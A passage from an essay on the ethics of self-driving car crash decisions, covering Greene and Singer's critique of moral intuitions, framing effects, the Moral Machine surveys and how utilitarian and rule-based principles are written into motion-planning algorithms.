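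Utilitarians benefit anyway, because refusals like this are a large part of the case against them. According to *Fresh Air?*, Singer objects to criticising a theory because it conflicts with common intuitions. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, Singer (2005) also rejected reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. In *Peter Singer on Ethics and Intuitions*, Hauskeller (2015) noted that ethicists, especially utilitarians, increasingly cite scientific findings to show that a common moral conviction is unfounded.

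Greene's version of the argument, given in the talk *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013), compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions are like the automatic settings, efficient but inflexible, while conscious reasoning is less efficient but more flexible. Good moral judgement needs both. In the article *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014), he argued that people should rely more on reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, because automatic reactions work well only if evolution, culture or experience has had a chance to shape them. Because he linked utilitarian responses with reasoning, he concluded that moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

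Unavoidable crashes seem unfamiliar in Greene's sense, since most drivers never have one to learn from. But it is hard to say what makes a problem unfamiliar, and Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's use of the idea. Software that steers towards a pavement is new, but people have always had to decide whether to endanger one person to protect others. Even if the problem is unfamiliar, Greene advises reasoning about it, and a follower of Ross who carefully compares duties is reasoning too.

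### Weak evidence and a borrowed intuition

The evidence that refusals come from automatic reactions is weak. The meta-analyses of hurried and distracted judgement found effects close to zero, and many people give utilitarian responses immediately. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* argues that Greene has not established the strong statistical connection his argument needs.

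A systematic review of 53 articles gives Greene's model more support. It covered situational factors, meaning influences on people's answers other than their personality or abilities. Factors that should help or hinder deliberation changed utilitarian responses by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in the direction the model predicts, and those that should affect emotion by 0.33. But nearly all the effects in the review were statistically significant, and there were signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. The meta-analysis of 68 studies, which included many null results, found an average effect of only 0.06.

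An automatic reaction can also be good. An experienced driver brakes when a ball rolls into the road, without stopping to think that a child may follow it. To show that refusals are unreliable, Greene and Singer therefore need the premise that refusals are triggered by features with no moral importance.

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that this premise is itself a moral intuition. Brain scans cannot show that physical force is morally irrelevant, so Greene and Singer have to judge this by thinking about it, just as other philosophers judge Footbridge. Berker concluded that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, which depends on a claim about what matters morally that people could have made without it.

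Greene can answer that experiments still show which factors people respond to. It might take a study to discover that juries gave harsher sentences to defendants of one race, but people wouldn't need a theory of justice to see the problem. The online survey *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* similarly argues that calling a factor irrelevant is part of a moral theory, but that some factors seem irrelevant on almost every theory. Muscular force is a plausible example, since few intuitionists would say that a killer does less wrong by using a trapdoor.

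More people approve of dropping a man through a trapdoor to save others than of pushing him. These answers are inconsistent, but the experiment does not show which one is mistaken, because both utilitarians and intuitionists can explain the difference. Greene takes the approval of the trapdoor as a sign that people overreact to pushing. An intuitionist can reply that distance makes people care too little about the man they are killing, as it may for someone who orders an air strike.

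The argument also has little bearing on the pavement case. Nobody pushes the bystander, and an intuitionist who wants the car to brake can appeal to the small gain from swerving and the bystander's right to be safe on a pavement. Neither reason depends on physical force, so Singer would have to show that they depend on something equally irrelevant.

### The same doubt about utilitarian principles

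Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that if evolution casts doubt on the duty not to kill, it also casts doubt on the utilitarian's starting beliefs that pain is bad and that people's wellbeing matters. Without those beliefs, utilitarians would have nothing to maximise. Evolution would favour creatures that held them whether or not they were true, because animals that avoid pain and look after their young leave more descendants.

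Singer, who shares Sidgwick's view that each person's good matters equally, has a partial reply. In 2012, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued that evolution cannot easily explain this principle, since caring as much about strangers as about one's own children does not help one's genes to spread. People who reach the principle have therefore presumably done so by reasoning. This argument may protect the principle, but it does not protect beliefs about what is good for people. Singer needs both to conclude that a car should minimise expected harm.

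Intuitionists also answer that their theory relies on reflection, not haste. In a doctoral dissertation that draws on Audi's work, Cameron (2014) defends a moderate intuitionism, which holds that any successful account of moral knowledge must rely on intuitions to some extent but also treat them as fallible. Cameron thinks this answers Singer, but he then raises an objection he considers more powerful, that social forces make it hard for people to recognise which of their intuitions are mistaken.

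Reflection may also only supply excuses for a first reaction. Greene describes an experiment in which people chose between pairs of tights and cited the knit or the elasticity as their reason. The pairs were identical, and people tended to choose the ones on the right. If moral reasoning is often like this, a year of discussion could leave engineers more confident in a prejudice. To answer this worry, an intuitionist needs evidence that careful judgements are more reliable than quick ones.

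### How wording and order change verdicts

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known test of how wording affects choices in 1981. They told people that a disease would kill 600 people unless officials adopted one of two programmes. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the first. When told instead that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22% chose it, though the outcomes were the same.

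*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. Experiments that gave each wording to a different group had an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. The results showed clear signs of publication bias, and adding 93 estimated missing results reduced the average to 0.22. Under the same approximation used for time pressure, an effect of 0.22 would move support from 50% to about 60%, and an effect of 0.50 to about 71%. Wording therefore seems to matter more than hurrying, which moved responses by only three or four percentage points.

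Most of these results come from the disease problem or variants of it, so they are only indirect evidence about crashes. But *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* describes an experiment in which the wording changed people's answers to a trolley problem. One version mentioned who would die under each option, and the other who would survive.

Estimating how many people would change their answer with the wording is harder. If 60% of one group approves of an act and 40% of another group approves of it under different wording, at least 20% of people must answer the two versions differently. In principle everyone could, if 60% approved only under the first wording and the other 40% only under the second. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis for inferring from such differences between groups that about 80% of intuitions do not change.

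The order in which people read cases also affects their judgements. People who read Footbridge before Switch are less likely to approve of turning the trolley, but reading Switch first does much less to make people approve of pushing the man. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concludes that, in general, an earlier case can make later judgements stricter but not more lenient. It finds little support for the idea that disgust makes people judge more harshly. Researchers have tried to induce disgust with a foul-smelling spray, unpleasant film clips and hypnosis, but several attempts to repeat those experiments failed.

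The review of 53 articles reports 36 situational factors that affect utilitarian responses, including alcohol, using a foreign language and the order of the cases. The number makes moral judgement sound more erratic than the evidence shows. Only 16 of the articles found an effect across all the dilemmas they tested, and some of the factors, such as the severity of the harm, are morally relevant on most theories. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations after outliers were removed, and publication bias has probably inflated it.

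McDonald and colleagues think framing effects are a problem for intuitionism. If people's answers change with the wording, some of those answers must be wrong, so people need independent reasons to trust them. One reply is that the wordings are not equivalent. A doctor who mentions the survival rate instead of the death rate may be hinting that the treatment is a good one. Intuitionists can also point out that the experiments tested verdicts about cases, which Ross never claimed were self-evident. Someone can change their mind about the disease programme without changing their view on whether it is wrong to injure people.

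This reply defends the principles but not the judgement needed to compare them. It is also unclear whether care or expertise improves that judgement. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of cases influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other people. In 2015, they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but wording and order influenced these participants as much as the others. Paulo and colleagues quote their conclusion that no level of philosophical expertise has yet been shown to reduce these influences.

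A short delay in an experiment is very different from months of design work, however. Engineers can describe the pavement case to one group of colleagues as a 20% chance that the bystander dies and to another as an 80% chance that he survives, then compare the groups' judgments. If the groups disagree, the engineers should not program either answer yet. A driver with a second to react cannot make this check.

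### When the excuse of haste runs out

Haste can excuse a driver who swerves onto a pavement in panic, but it does not make the swerve right. This matters if engineers want a car to behave like a human driver. Suppose 70% of drivers swerve left when a lorry suddenly pulls out in front of them. If a manufacturer programs its cars to swerve left for that reason, it is deliberately copying an action that people excuse only because drivers do it without thinking. The same is true if the engineers train the software on human choices. They would need evidence that swerving left is safer or fairer, and the fact that most drivers do it by reflex does not show that it is either.

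Designers can claim part of the driver's excuse, because they cannot foresee every situation. Whether they are to blame depends on what they could reasonably have anticipated and tested. A team that never considered that there might be people on the pavement has a much weaker excuse than one whose software mistook a reflection for a child.

Engineers may still learn from human reactions what other people expect. A pedestrian who sees a car braking in its lane may step aside. If the car then swerves the same way because its software has calculated a slightly lower expected harm, it could hit the pedestrian. This risk gives engineers a reason to make the car predictable, even if the reflex people expect has no moral authority.

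### Whether people hold machines to other standards

In 2015, Bertram Malle and his colleagues asked people about a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Some participants read about a human repairman and others about a robot. Participants expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner more than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more if it did not. In a follow-up the next year, Malle's group showed people pictures of the robot. People judged the robot differently from the human when it looked mechanical but not when it looked like a person, so the difference may depend on how people imagine the machine.

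For cars, the difference between judgements of humans and machines seems smaller. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019), 184 people watched virtual-reality crashes involving either a human driver or a self-driving car, saw both possible manoeuvres and chose the more acceptable one. The type of driver made no statistically significant difference in any of three scenarios, but the p-values were all between 0.07 and 0.10, so the study could have missed modest differences.

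In one scenario, a car could hit either two people on the road or one on the pavement; in another version, it was four or two. The researchers' model estimated an 84% chance that a participant would find it more acceptable to endanger the smaller group on the pavement. In another scenario, a car could hit two pedestrians or endanger its two occupants by hitting a parked van, and participants almost always preferred that it hit the van. But when the car could avoid the pedestrians only by driving off a cliff, the chance that a participant would prefer to endanger the occupants fell to 53%.

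In a second study, 368 people watched simple animations online. Participants who saw the emergency from the viewpoint of the pedestrians straight ahead wanted a self-driving car to swerve towards one person as soon as this would spare two. For a human driver, their approval did not clearly rise until swerving would spare three. When the alternative was to endanger the car's occupant, participants also agreed more about self-driving cars than about human drivers, whichever viewpoint they saw. Kallioinen and colleagues concluded that people judge both kinds of driver largely alike but more strongly prefer that self-driving cars minimise harm. The evidence for this preference is weak because it appeared only in interactions between several factors, not as an overall difference.

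There could be a good reason to hold a self-driving car to a stricter standard than a human driver. Morality may permit drivers to protect their own lives, but software has no life to protect, and its designers are not in danger. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who programmed a self-driving car were more willing than people who drove in a simulator to endanger the car's occupants to save pedestrians. That result fits this explanation, but the drivers may simply have had less time to think.

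These results do not settle the pavement case, where the gain from swerving is small. In 2018, Björn Meder and his colleagues asked people about self-driving cars that could stay in lane or swerve, with a known or unknown chance of a collision either way. People often considered braking in lane a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise expected loss. This view supports the intuitionist's verdict in the pavement case, but it may also reflect a utilitarian worry that the car's estimates are wrong.

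### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016, is the largest survey of opinions about such crashes. Visitors see pictures of a self-driving car that must kill one of two individuals or groups, and they choose which. Each round has 13 dilemmas, which vary nine features, including the number of victims, their ages and whether they are crossing legally. In 2018, Edmond Awad and his colleagues reported nearly 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories.

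They measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For example, the probability that participants would spare the larger group was 0.51 higher than the probability that they would spare the smaller one. Sparing one side means killing the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and participants must have spared the larger group about 76% of the time. The last column of the table converts the other results the same way.

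| Preference | Difference in probability | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger people over older | 0.49 | 75% |
| People crossing legally over people who are not | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit people over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
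| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Preferences differed between regions. Participants in many East Asian countries gave much less weight to youth, and those in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status. Awad and his colleagues thought policymakers should at least know about such differences.

The huge sample does not make the answers morally reliable. Even if each of the 2.3 million people had given only one answer, random sampling error would be about 0.03 percentage points. But the participants were people who chose to visit the website, and a larger sample would not correct a biased question or a widespread prejudice. The preference for sparing people of higher status is as strong as the preference for sparing people crossing legally, yet hardly any utilitarian or intuitionist would defend it.

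### A missing option

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that the Moral Machine had forced people to express preferences they did not really have. In 2020, they offered some participants a third option, to treat both kinds of people equally. Their two studies had 2,352 and 843 participants, respectively. The table shows the results for age and number of lives.

| Preferred policy | Two options, first study | Equality added, first study | Equality added, second study |
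|---|---|---|---|
| Save the young | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat young and old equally | Not offered | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Save more lives | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat larger and smaller groups equally | Not offered | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Paulo and colleagues point out a flaw in the first study. The equality option was the only one that did not mention killing, so people may have thought it meant that nobody would die. The second study corrected the wording. Most people still wanted the car to treat the young and the old equally, but more than four in five wanted it to save the larger number of people. The Moral Machine therefore probably exaggerates how much people want cars to favour the young, but its result about numbers is better supported.

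Awad and his colleagues replied with unpublished data from their own website. After the dilemmas, participants could adjust sliders that showed their preferences, where the middle position gave both sides equal weight. More than 99% of the 585,531 people offered the sliders moved at least one, but the strong preferences for saving more lives and younger people remained. Paulo and colleagues note that participants may not have wanted to contradict the choices they had just made, so the sliders are a weaker test than offering a third option at the start.

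It is also unclear what people mean by equality. They may want the car to ignore personal features and stay on course, or to choose at random. With five people in one lane and one in the other, a random choice would kill the five half the time. Hardly anyone who chose equality can have wanted more deaths, so the surveys do not show which software these participants would accept.

### Opinion, judgement and acceptance

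John Harris criticized the Moral Machine for ignoring the law and for treating hasty preferences as morality. He compared asking the public what a car should do to asking people whether they would prefer the world to be flat. He argued that public morality develops over a long time through history, literature and experience, and that quick answers to something like a computer game cannot capture it.

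Paulo and colleagues agree that majorities can be wrong, but point out that philosophers can be too. They do not think opinion alone should settle the matter, because a majority might vote to endanger a minority. If 70% of a population were old, for example, a vote to spare old people first would prove little. They also defend using unrealistic cases. A single answer to such a case may be worthless, but if millions of people answer two similar cases differently, philosophers can investigate what caused the difference.

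The trapdoor experiment gives a reason to doubt even those contrasts. People's answers changed with a feature that hardly anyone would defend as morally important, and after decades, philosophers have not agreed on a principle that explains all the usual verdicts about trolleys. If reactions to trolley cases are this confused, reactions to similar crashes may be too, and the added risks and uncertainty probably make those reactions more confused. If so, engineers would do better to start from general judgements, for instance that people who travel by car should not pass the danger on to pedestrians.

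That advice is harder for an intuitionist to follow than for a utilitarian, because Ross relied on judgement about the particular case to settle conflicts between duties. In the pavement case, one general judgement favours fewer deaths and another favours the person on the pavement. Someone still has to weigh them, although a group that gives reasons and tests different wordings is better placed to do so than a website visitor choosing between two pictures.

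The best defence of surveys is the practical one made by Kallioinen and colleagues, who argue that self-driving cars need public acceptance and that research can show where ethical guidelines and public opinion are likely to clash. For example, the German commission's guidelines protect uninvolved people, but the researchers' participants usually accepted swerving onto a pavement to spare a larger group. The researchers also stress that regulation should not be based on answers to simplified dilemmas. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, has said that it was never meant to decide by poll what cars should do. However, he thought it unfortunate that German citizens had no chance to express a preference when the commission's experts disagreed.

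Most of these surveys, though, ask only which option people prefer, not which options they would accept. Suppose 60% of people would choose policy A, but the other 40% would refuse to share the road with cars that followed it. If 90% could tolerate policy B, it might win more public acceptance despite being the first choice of only 40%. Researchers would have to ask people which policies they could tolerate. They would also have to ask again later, because Paulo and colleagues expect standards to change once self-driving cars are normal and people no longer compare them with human drivers.

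## Writing the two views into driving software

### Whether the choice ever arises

Some engineers think self-driving cars will never have to choose between victims. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, a former Waymo director, calls the trolley problem for cars a myth because, in theory, such a car should always be able to prevent a crash. These cars cannot prevent every crash, since a robotaxi struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. But that crash did not involve a dilemma, because braking endangered nobody else.

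Real dilemmas must be rare. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the official count of US traffic deaths in 2024 as 39,254. If one death in a thousand involved a choice between victims, there would be about 39 such deaths a year, and preventing ordinary crashes would matter far more.

Simple arithmetic also supports Twohig. Suppose a car must move 2.5 metres sideways to miss the people in front of it, takes 0.2 seconds to respond, and can brake or accelerate sideways at 8 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, it needs 14.8 metres to stop and 13.8 metres to steer clear, so steering can save people whom braking can't only if they appear between 13.8 and 14.8 metres ahead. In the original case the five are 12 metres ahead. The car can move only about 1.8 metres sideways in that distance, so it would miss them all only if they were standing towards one side of the lane.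 At 100 km/h, the range widens to between 27.5 and 53.8 metres, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed while steering distance rises in proportion to it. Dilemmas are therefore more likely on fast roads, which have few pedestrians.

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) cites philosophers who make a related objection. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016) argue that cars are unlikely to meet such stark choices in routine driving, and Johannes Himmelreich (2018) argues that everyday situations, with lower stakes but more complexity, deserve more attention. For example, a car approaching a crossing with poor visibility can slow down to protect pedestrians or maintain its speed to keep traffic flowing.

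These everyday choices are also the best reply to the objection. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, an announcement from an ethics institute in Munich, points out that when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps already affect who bears more risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet passes cyclists 100 million times a year. If the cars leave a gap of one metre, four cyclists and one person in an oncoming car die each year. If they leave a metre and a half, two cyclists and two people in oncoming cars die. Any passing distance divides the risk between the two groups, so the engineers who choose it are deciding between the same kinds of claims as in the pavement case, though the risks are much smaller and arise far more often.

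### How a motion planner picks a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works in a repeating cycle:

1. It generates many possible paths, each a series of positions and speeds over the next few seconds.
2. It predicts where other road users will go. A neural network gives the most likely route for each of them and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it.
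3. For each path and each person, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the likely harm. It does this for every moment along the path and keeps the highest result as that person's risk.
4. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, depending for instance on whether they are free of collisions and keep risk below a set maximum, and considers only the best level available.
5. It scores the remaining paths, starts to follow the one with the lowest cost, and begins again.

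If the cycle takes a tenth of a second, the planner runs about eleven times before the car in the 50 km/h case reaches the five. Each cycle limits the options in the next, since a car that has braked in a straight line for half a second can no longer get onto the pavement. If braking and swerving have nearly equal scores, the planner might also start to swerve and then switch back to braking, which could be worse than doing either throughout. Engineers can prevent this by making the planner keep to its choice unless another path becomes much better.

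Estimating harm takes two formulas. The first gives the sudden change in speed that a collision causes for road user A, who has mass m_A and collides with road user B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (their speed relative to each other)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 6.7 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 6.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.3 m/s. The second formula turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

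H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from US crash records and depend on whether a vehicle protects the person and where the impact occurs. H is roughly the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues left out age and sex. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but a planner that uses H treats the two as equally bad.

### Adding up the harm

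The most direct way to program the utilitarian view is to make the planner choose the path u with the lowest total expected harm, H_total(u). In the 50 km/h case, the car then steers into the barrier, or onto the pavement if there is no barrier.

A planner for ordinary driving must also penalise slow progress and discomfort, or the safest choice would be not to drive at all. Geisslinger and colleagues add these penalties to the one for risk as long as the planner can find a valid path. If it cannot, they drop both and minimise risk alone. Engineers who kept them in an emergency would be weighing a smoother ride against someone's life, which neither utilitarians nor intuitionists would accept.

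### Ruling options out first

An intuitionist would rather remove some paths before the planner adds anything up. This is a hard constraint, for example:

minimise H_total(u), subject to R_b(u) ≤ τ for every bystander b

Here R_b is the risk to a bystander on the pavement and τ is the highest risk the designers allow. If τ is 1%, the limit rules out the swerve, so the car brakes, or steers into the barrier if there is one. If the designers also forbid large risks to the passenger, the car brakes whether or not there is a barrier.

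In *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes and their colleagues at Stanford treated duties as constraints and consequences as costs, so that one controller could include both. Engineers can also treat a rule as a cost. If crossing a solid line has a high cost, the car will cross it to avoid a person but not to save time. In choosing between a constraint and a cost, engineers face Ross's question of whether anything can outweigh a duty.

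Some regulators have already written a constraint of this kind. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets a car swerve to avoid a crash only under three conditions. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, must not cause a collision with anyone in the new path, and must not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. The second condition would rule out swerving onto the pavement. The first would probably rule out swerving into the barrier, because that raises the passenger's risk from nothing to 10%. The regulation does not govern a driverless taxi on a city street, but Hölzer expects rules for lower levels of automation to influence later ones.

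Designers can also put several aims in a strict, or lexicographic, order. The planner optimises for the first aim and uses the second only to choose among paths that tie on the first. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) mentions a planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order. If the order is bystanders, then people in the road, then passengers, the 50 km/h car hits the barrier. If passengers come first, the planner rules out the barrier first, although EU rules would not allow that order.

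Exact ties almost never happen with real measurements, so the first aim can settle the choice by itself. Suppose one path gives a pedestrian a 5.00% risk of death and the passenger a 90% risk, and another gives the pedestrian a 5.01% risk and the passenger no risk. A car that ranks pedestrians strictly first takes the first path. Designers can treat small differences as ties, but deciding how small means weighing one person's risk against another's again.

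Constraints can also conflict. If there are people on both pavements and in the lane, a rule against endangering anyone forbids every path, so the software needs instructions for which rule to relax. The Munich planner solves this with its validity levels, moving to the next level when the best one contains no paths.

Li and Okhrin use a weaker kind of constraint in their own system, EthicAR, which learns to drive by trial and error on recorded traffic. If J(π) is the expected reward of a driving policy π and D(π) its expected ethical cost, the training aims to

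maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

The ethical cost combines the probability of a collision with its severity, and η is the limit on that cost. During training, a penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays within it. Dangerous moments are rare in real traffic, so the system replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report that the system had lower ethical risk than those they compared it with and drove no worse.

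The limit applies to an average, though. Suppose η is 0.01 and a car goes through 99 situations with a cost of 0.005 each and one with a cost of 0.50. Ignoring the extra weight that the method gives to earlier moments, the average is 0.00995, so the policy meets the limit even though it puts somebody in grave danger once. An intuitionist who wants to protect each bystander needs a limit that applies to each emergency.

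The best-known hard constraint outside driving comes from military robotics. In 2009, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and two co-workers described an "ethical governor" for armed robots. Before the robot may fire, the governor checks the proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules for the mission. The attack must break no prohibition, and at least one rule must require it. The governor then searches for the weapon and aim that would do the least damage to civilians, and blocks the attack if that damage would still be out of proportion to the attack's military value. This works because the robot can hold its fire in doubtful cases, but a car about to hit five people has no equally harmless option.

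### One score for several principles

Geisslinger and colleagues thought that no single principle was enough, so they combined five. Their planner was the first, as far as they knew, to put the recommendations of a European Commission expert group into practice, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. One principle is the cap on individual risk in the fourth step of the cycle. The other four make up the cost of risk:

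J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. For n people with risks R₁ to Rₙ, the terms are:

- J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n, the average risk. This is the utilitarian part.
- J_E, the average difference in risk between two people, over all possible pairs. It is lowest when everyone faces the same risk.
- J_M = (the largest H)^γ, the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. The exponent γ is at least 1 and reduces the influence of this term.
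- J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, a discount for people who are responsible for the danger. Each r is at least 0 and less than 1.

A person can be responsible for a collision by breaking a traffic rule or, to a small extent, just by using a heavy vehicle. To detect a broken rule, the software works out everywhere the person could legally go. If the collision would happen outside that area, the person may be partly responsible for it.

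The table applies the first three terms to the seven people in the 50 km/h case. It assumes that a collision is certain for anyone in the car's path, that harm means the risk of death, that γ is 1 and that nobody is responsible.

| Manoeuvre | Average risk | Inequality | Worst harm | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
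| Swerve into the barrier | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.100 | 0.143 |

If the three terms have equal weights, the car brakes, even if there is a barrier. Average risk favours the barrier, but the other two terms favour braking because it spreads the danger thinly. For the car to choose the barrier over braking, average risk would need about 2.6 times the weight of each of the other terms. If there is no barrier, it would need about 26 times the weight of each for the car to choose the pavement.

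The exponent γ matters as much as the weights, though hardly anyone in a public debate about self-driving cars would think to ask about it. If γ is 2, the worst-harm scores become 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.01. With equal weights, the barrier now scores better than braking (0.053 against 0.062), so the passenger bears the danger.

The equality term can also make things worse for some people without helping anyone. Suppose the car had a second way to brake that gives the five the same 5% risk each but also exposes the bystander and the passenger to 5%. With equal weights, this would score 0.100, compared with 0.110 for ordinary braking, so the planner would choose it. Philosophers call this levelling down, and few people on either side would defend it here. In this example, the planner levels down whenever the weight on equality is more than 60% of the weight on average risk.

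The responsibility term is also flawed as printed, because it is not divided by the number of people, as the average-risk term is. With seven people, anyone whose responsibility is above one-seventh counts negatively, so increasing that person's risk improves a trajectory's score. Geisslinger and colleagues say they chose the weight to prevent this, so the missing division is probably a slip. With the division restored, a responsibility of 0.2 for each of the five would reduce their combined expected harm from 0.25 to 0.20, and average risk would no longer favour the pavement.

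The cap on individual risk has little effect once a crash is unavoidable. A limit suitable for normal driving would be far below 5%, so every option in the 50 km/h case exceeds it and the planner uses the score instead. The cap matters more before that point, when it can stop a car from overtaking a cyclist with too little room, because staying behind is a valid alternative.

### What simulations found

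Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with their planner than with the selfish one. The risks to the car itself were similar.

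The results were less clear when Geisslinger and colleagues counted harm in the simulated crashes instead of estimated risk. The ethical and selfish planners then caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. That is plausible, but the planner is meant to reduce harm in crashes. They also did not test the responsibility term, because the simulated road users followed fixed routes and did not react to the car.

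Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the criticism as saying that some of the planner's principles are taken out of context and may directly oppose each other. The pavement case shows such a conflict, since average risk and worst harm favour different manoeuvres. Protecting the worst-off is a good example of a principle taken out of context, because Geisslinger and colleagues credit it to Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society and not for single acts.

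An intuitionist expects duties to conflict, so opposing principles are not necessarily a mistake. But Ross wanted a fresh judgement about each conflict, whereas the same set of weights settles all of them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a future social consensus and suggest that countries, or even individual users, might choose different ones. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that many owners would protect themselves if they could choose.

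Tolksdorf and colleagues tried a simpler mixture. They distinguish the risk of a collision from the car's perspective from the risk from another road user's perspective. A cyclist in a lorry's blind spot may see the lorry perfectly well, for example, while the lorry driver has no idea where the cyclist is. Their planner can minimise the car's own risk (egoistic), other people's (altruistic) or the average of the two:

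J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective version raised the car's own risk cost by 7% to 9% compared with the egoistic version, and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8% to 22%. The altruistic version had the highest total risk cost because it put so much risk on the car. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned in front of oncoming traffic, while the other two versions waited.

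These results suggest that a small sacrifice by passengers can help other people a lot. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues had to choose by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car, and their simulated traffic did not react to it. They also say the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision hurts each side. That seems wrong, since the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian a much larger change in speed than the car.

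### Scoring paths by people's reasons

Another approach scores paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people affected. It comes from the idea of meaningful human control, which Suryana and colleagues trace to the debate about automated weapons. Part of the idea is that a machine's behaviour should respond to relevant human reasons. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned this into a score for each path T:

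S(T) = B(w) × [w₁S₁(T) + … + wₙSₙ(T)]

Each S measures how well the path satisfies one person's reasons, and w is that person's weight. The balance term B is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is 0.

The test case for the score was a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker cared about lane rules, a driver about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Other weights changed the order.

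That result favours squeezing past the cyclist, which should worry anyone who expects equal weights to be fair. When Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about a similar case, the experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the overtaking rule. The balance term cannot change which path ranks first once the weights are fixed, because it multiplies every path's score by the same amount. The score is more useful for its intended purpose of checking a planner's choices, since it shows engineers whose reasons a path neglects.

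Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, tested a model that would combine more than the two schools. In the agent-deed-consequence model, people quickly judge a person's character and intentions (A), the act itself (D) and its results (C), each as good or bad, and combine them into a moral judgement (MJ). For instance, a well-meaning person who does a good deed with bad results still gets approval:

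[A+] [D+] [C−] = [MJ+]

In two experiments with written stories, Dubljević and colleagues found that all three components affected people's judgements, and that the strength of these effects differed when the stakes were high. Dubljević later proposed the model as a basis for self-driving cars.

The model does not seem to settle the pavement case. If everyone involved means well, braking is a good deed with the worse result, [A+] [D+] [C−], and swerving is a bad deed with the better result, [A+] [D−] [C+]. Under the published formulas, both receive a positive moral judgment, [MJ+]. Plus and minus signs also cannot distinguish a reduction of 0.05 expected deaths from a gain of four lives. Engineers would have to replace the signs with amounts and weights, which would produce another mixed score. The model's main addition is the agent, which might help if someone deliberately steps in front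 of cars to make them swerve.

### Learning from human judgements

Engineers can train software on people's choices instead of writing weights themselves. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) describes a component that takes over only when braking cannot prevent a collision, then keeps the car on course or swerves left or right.

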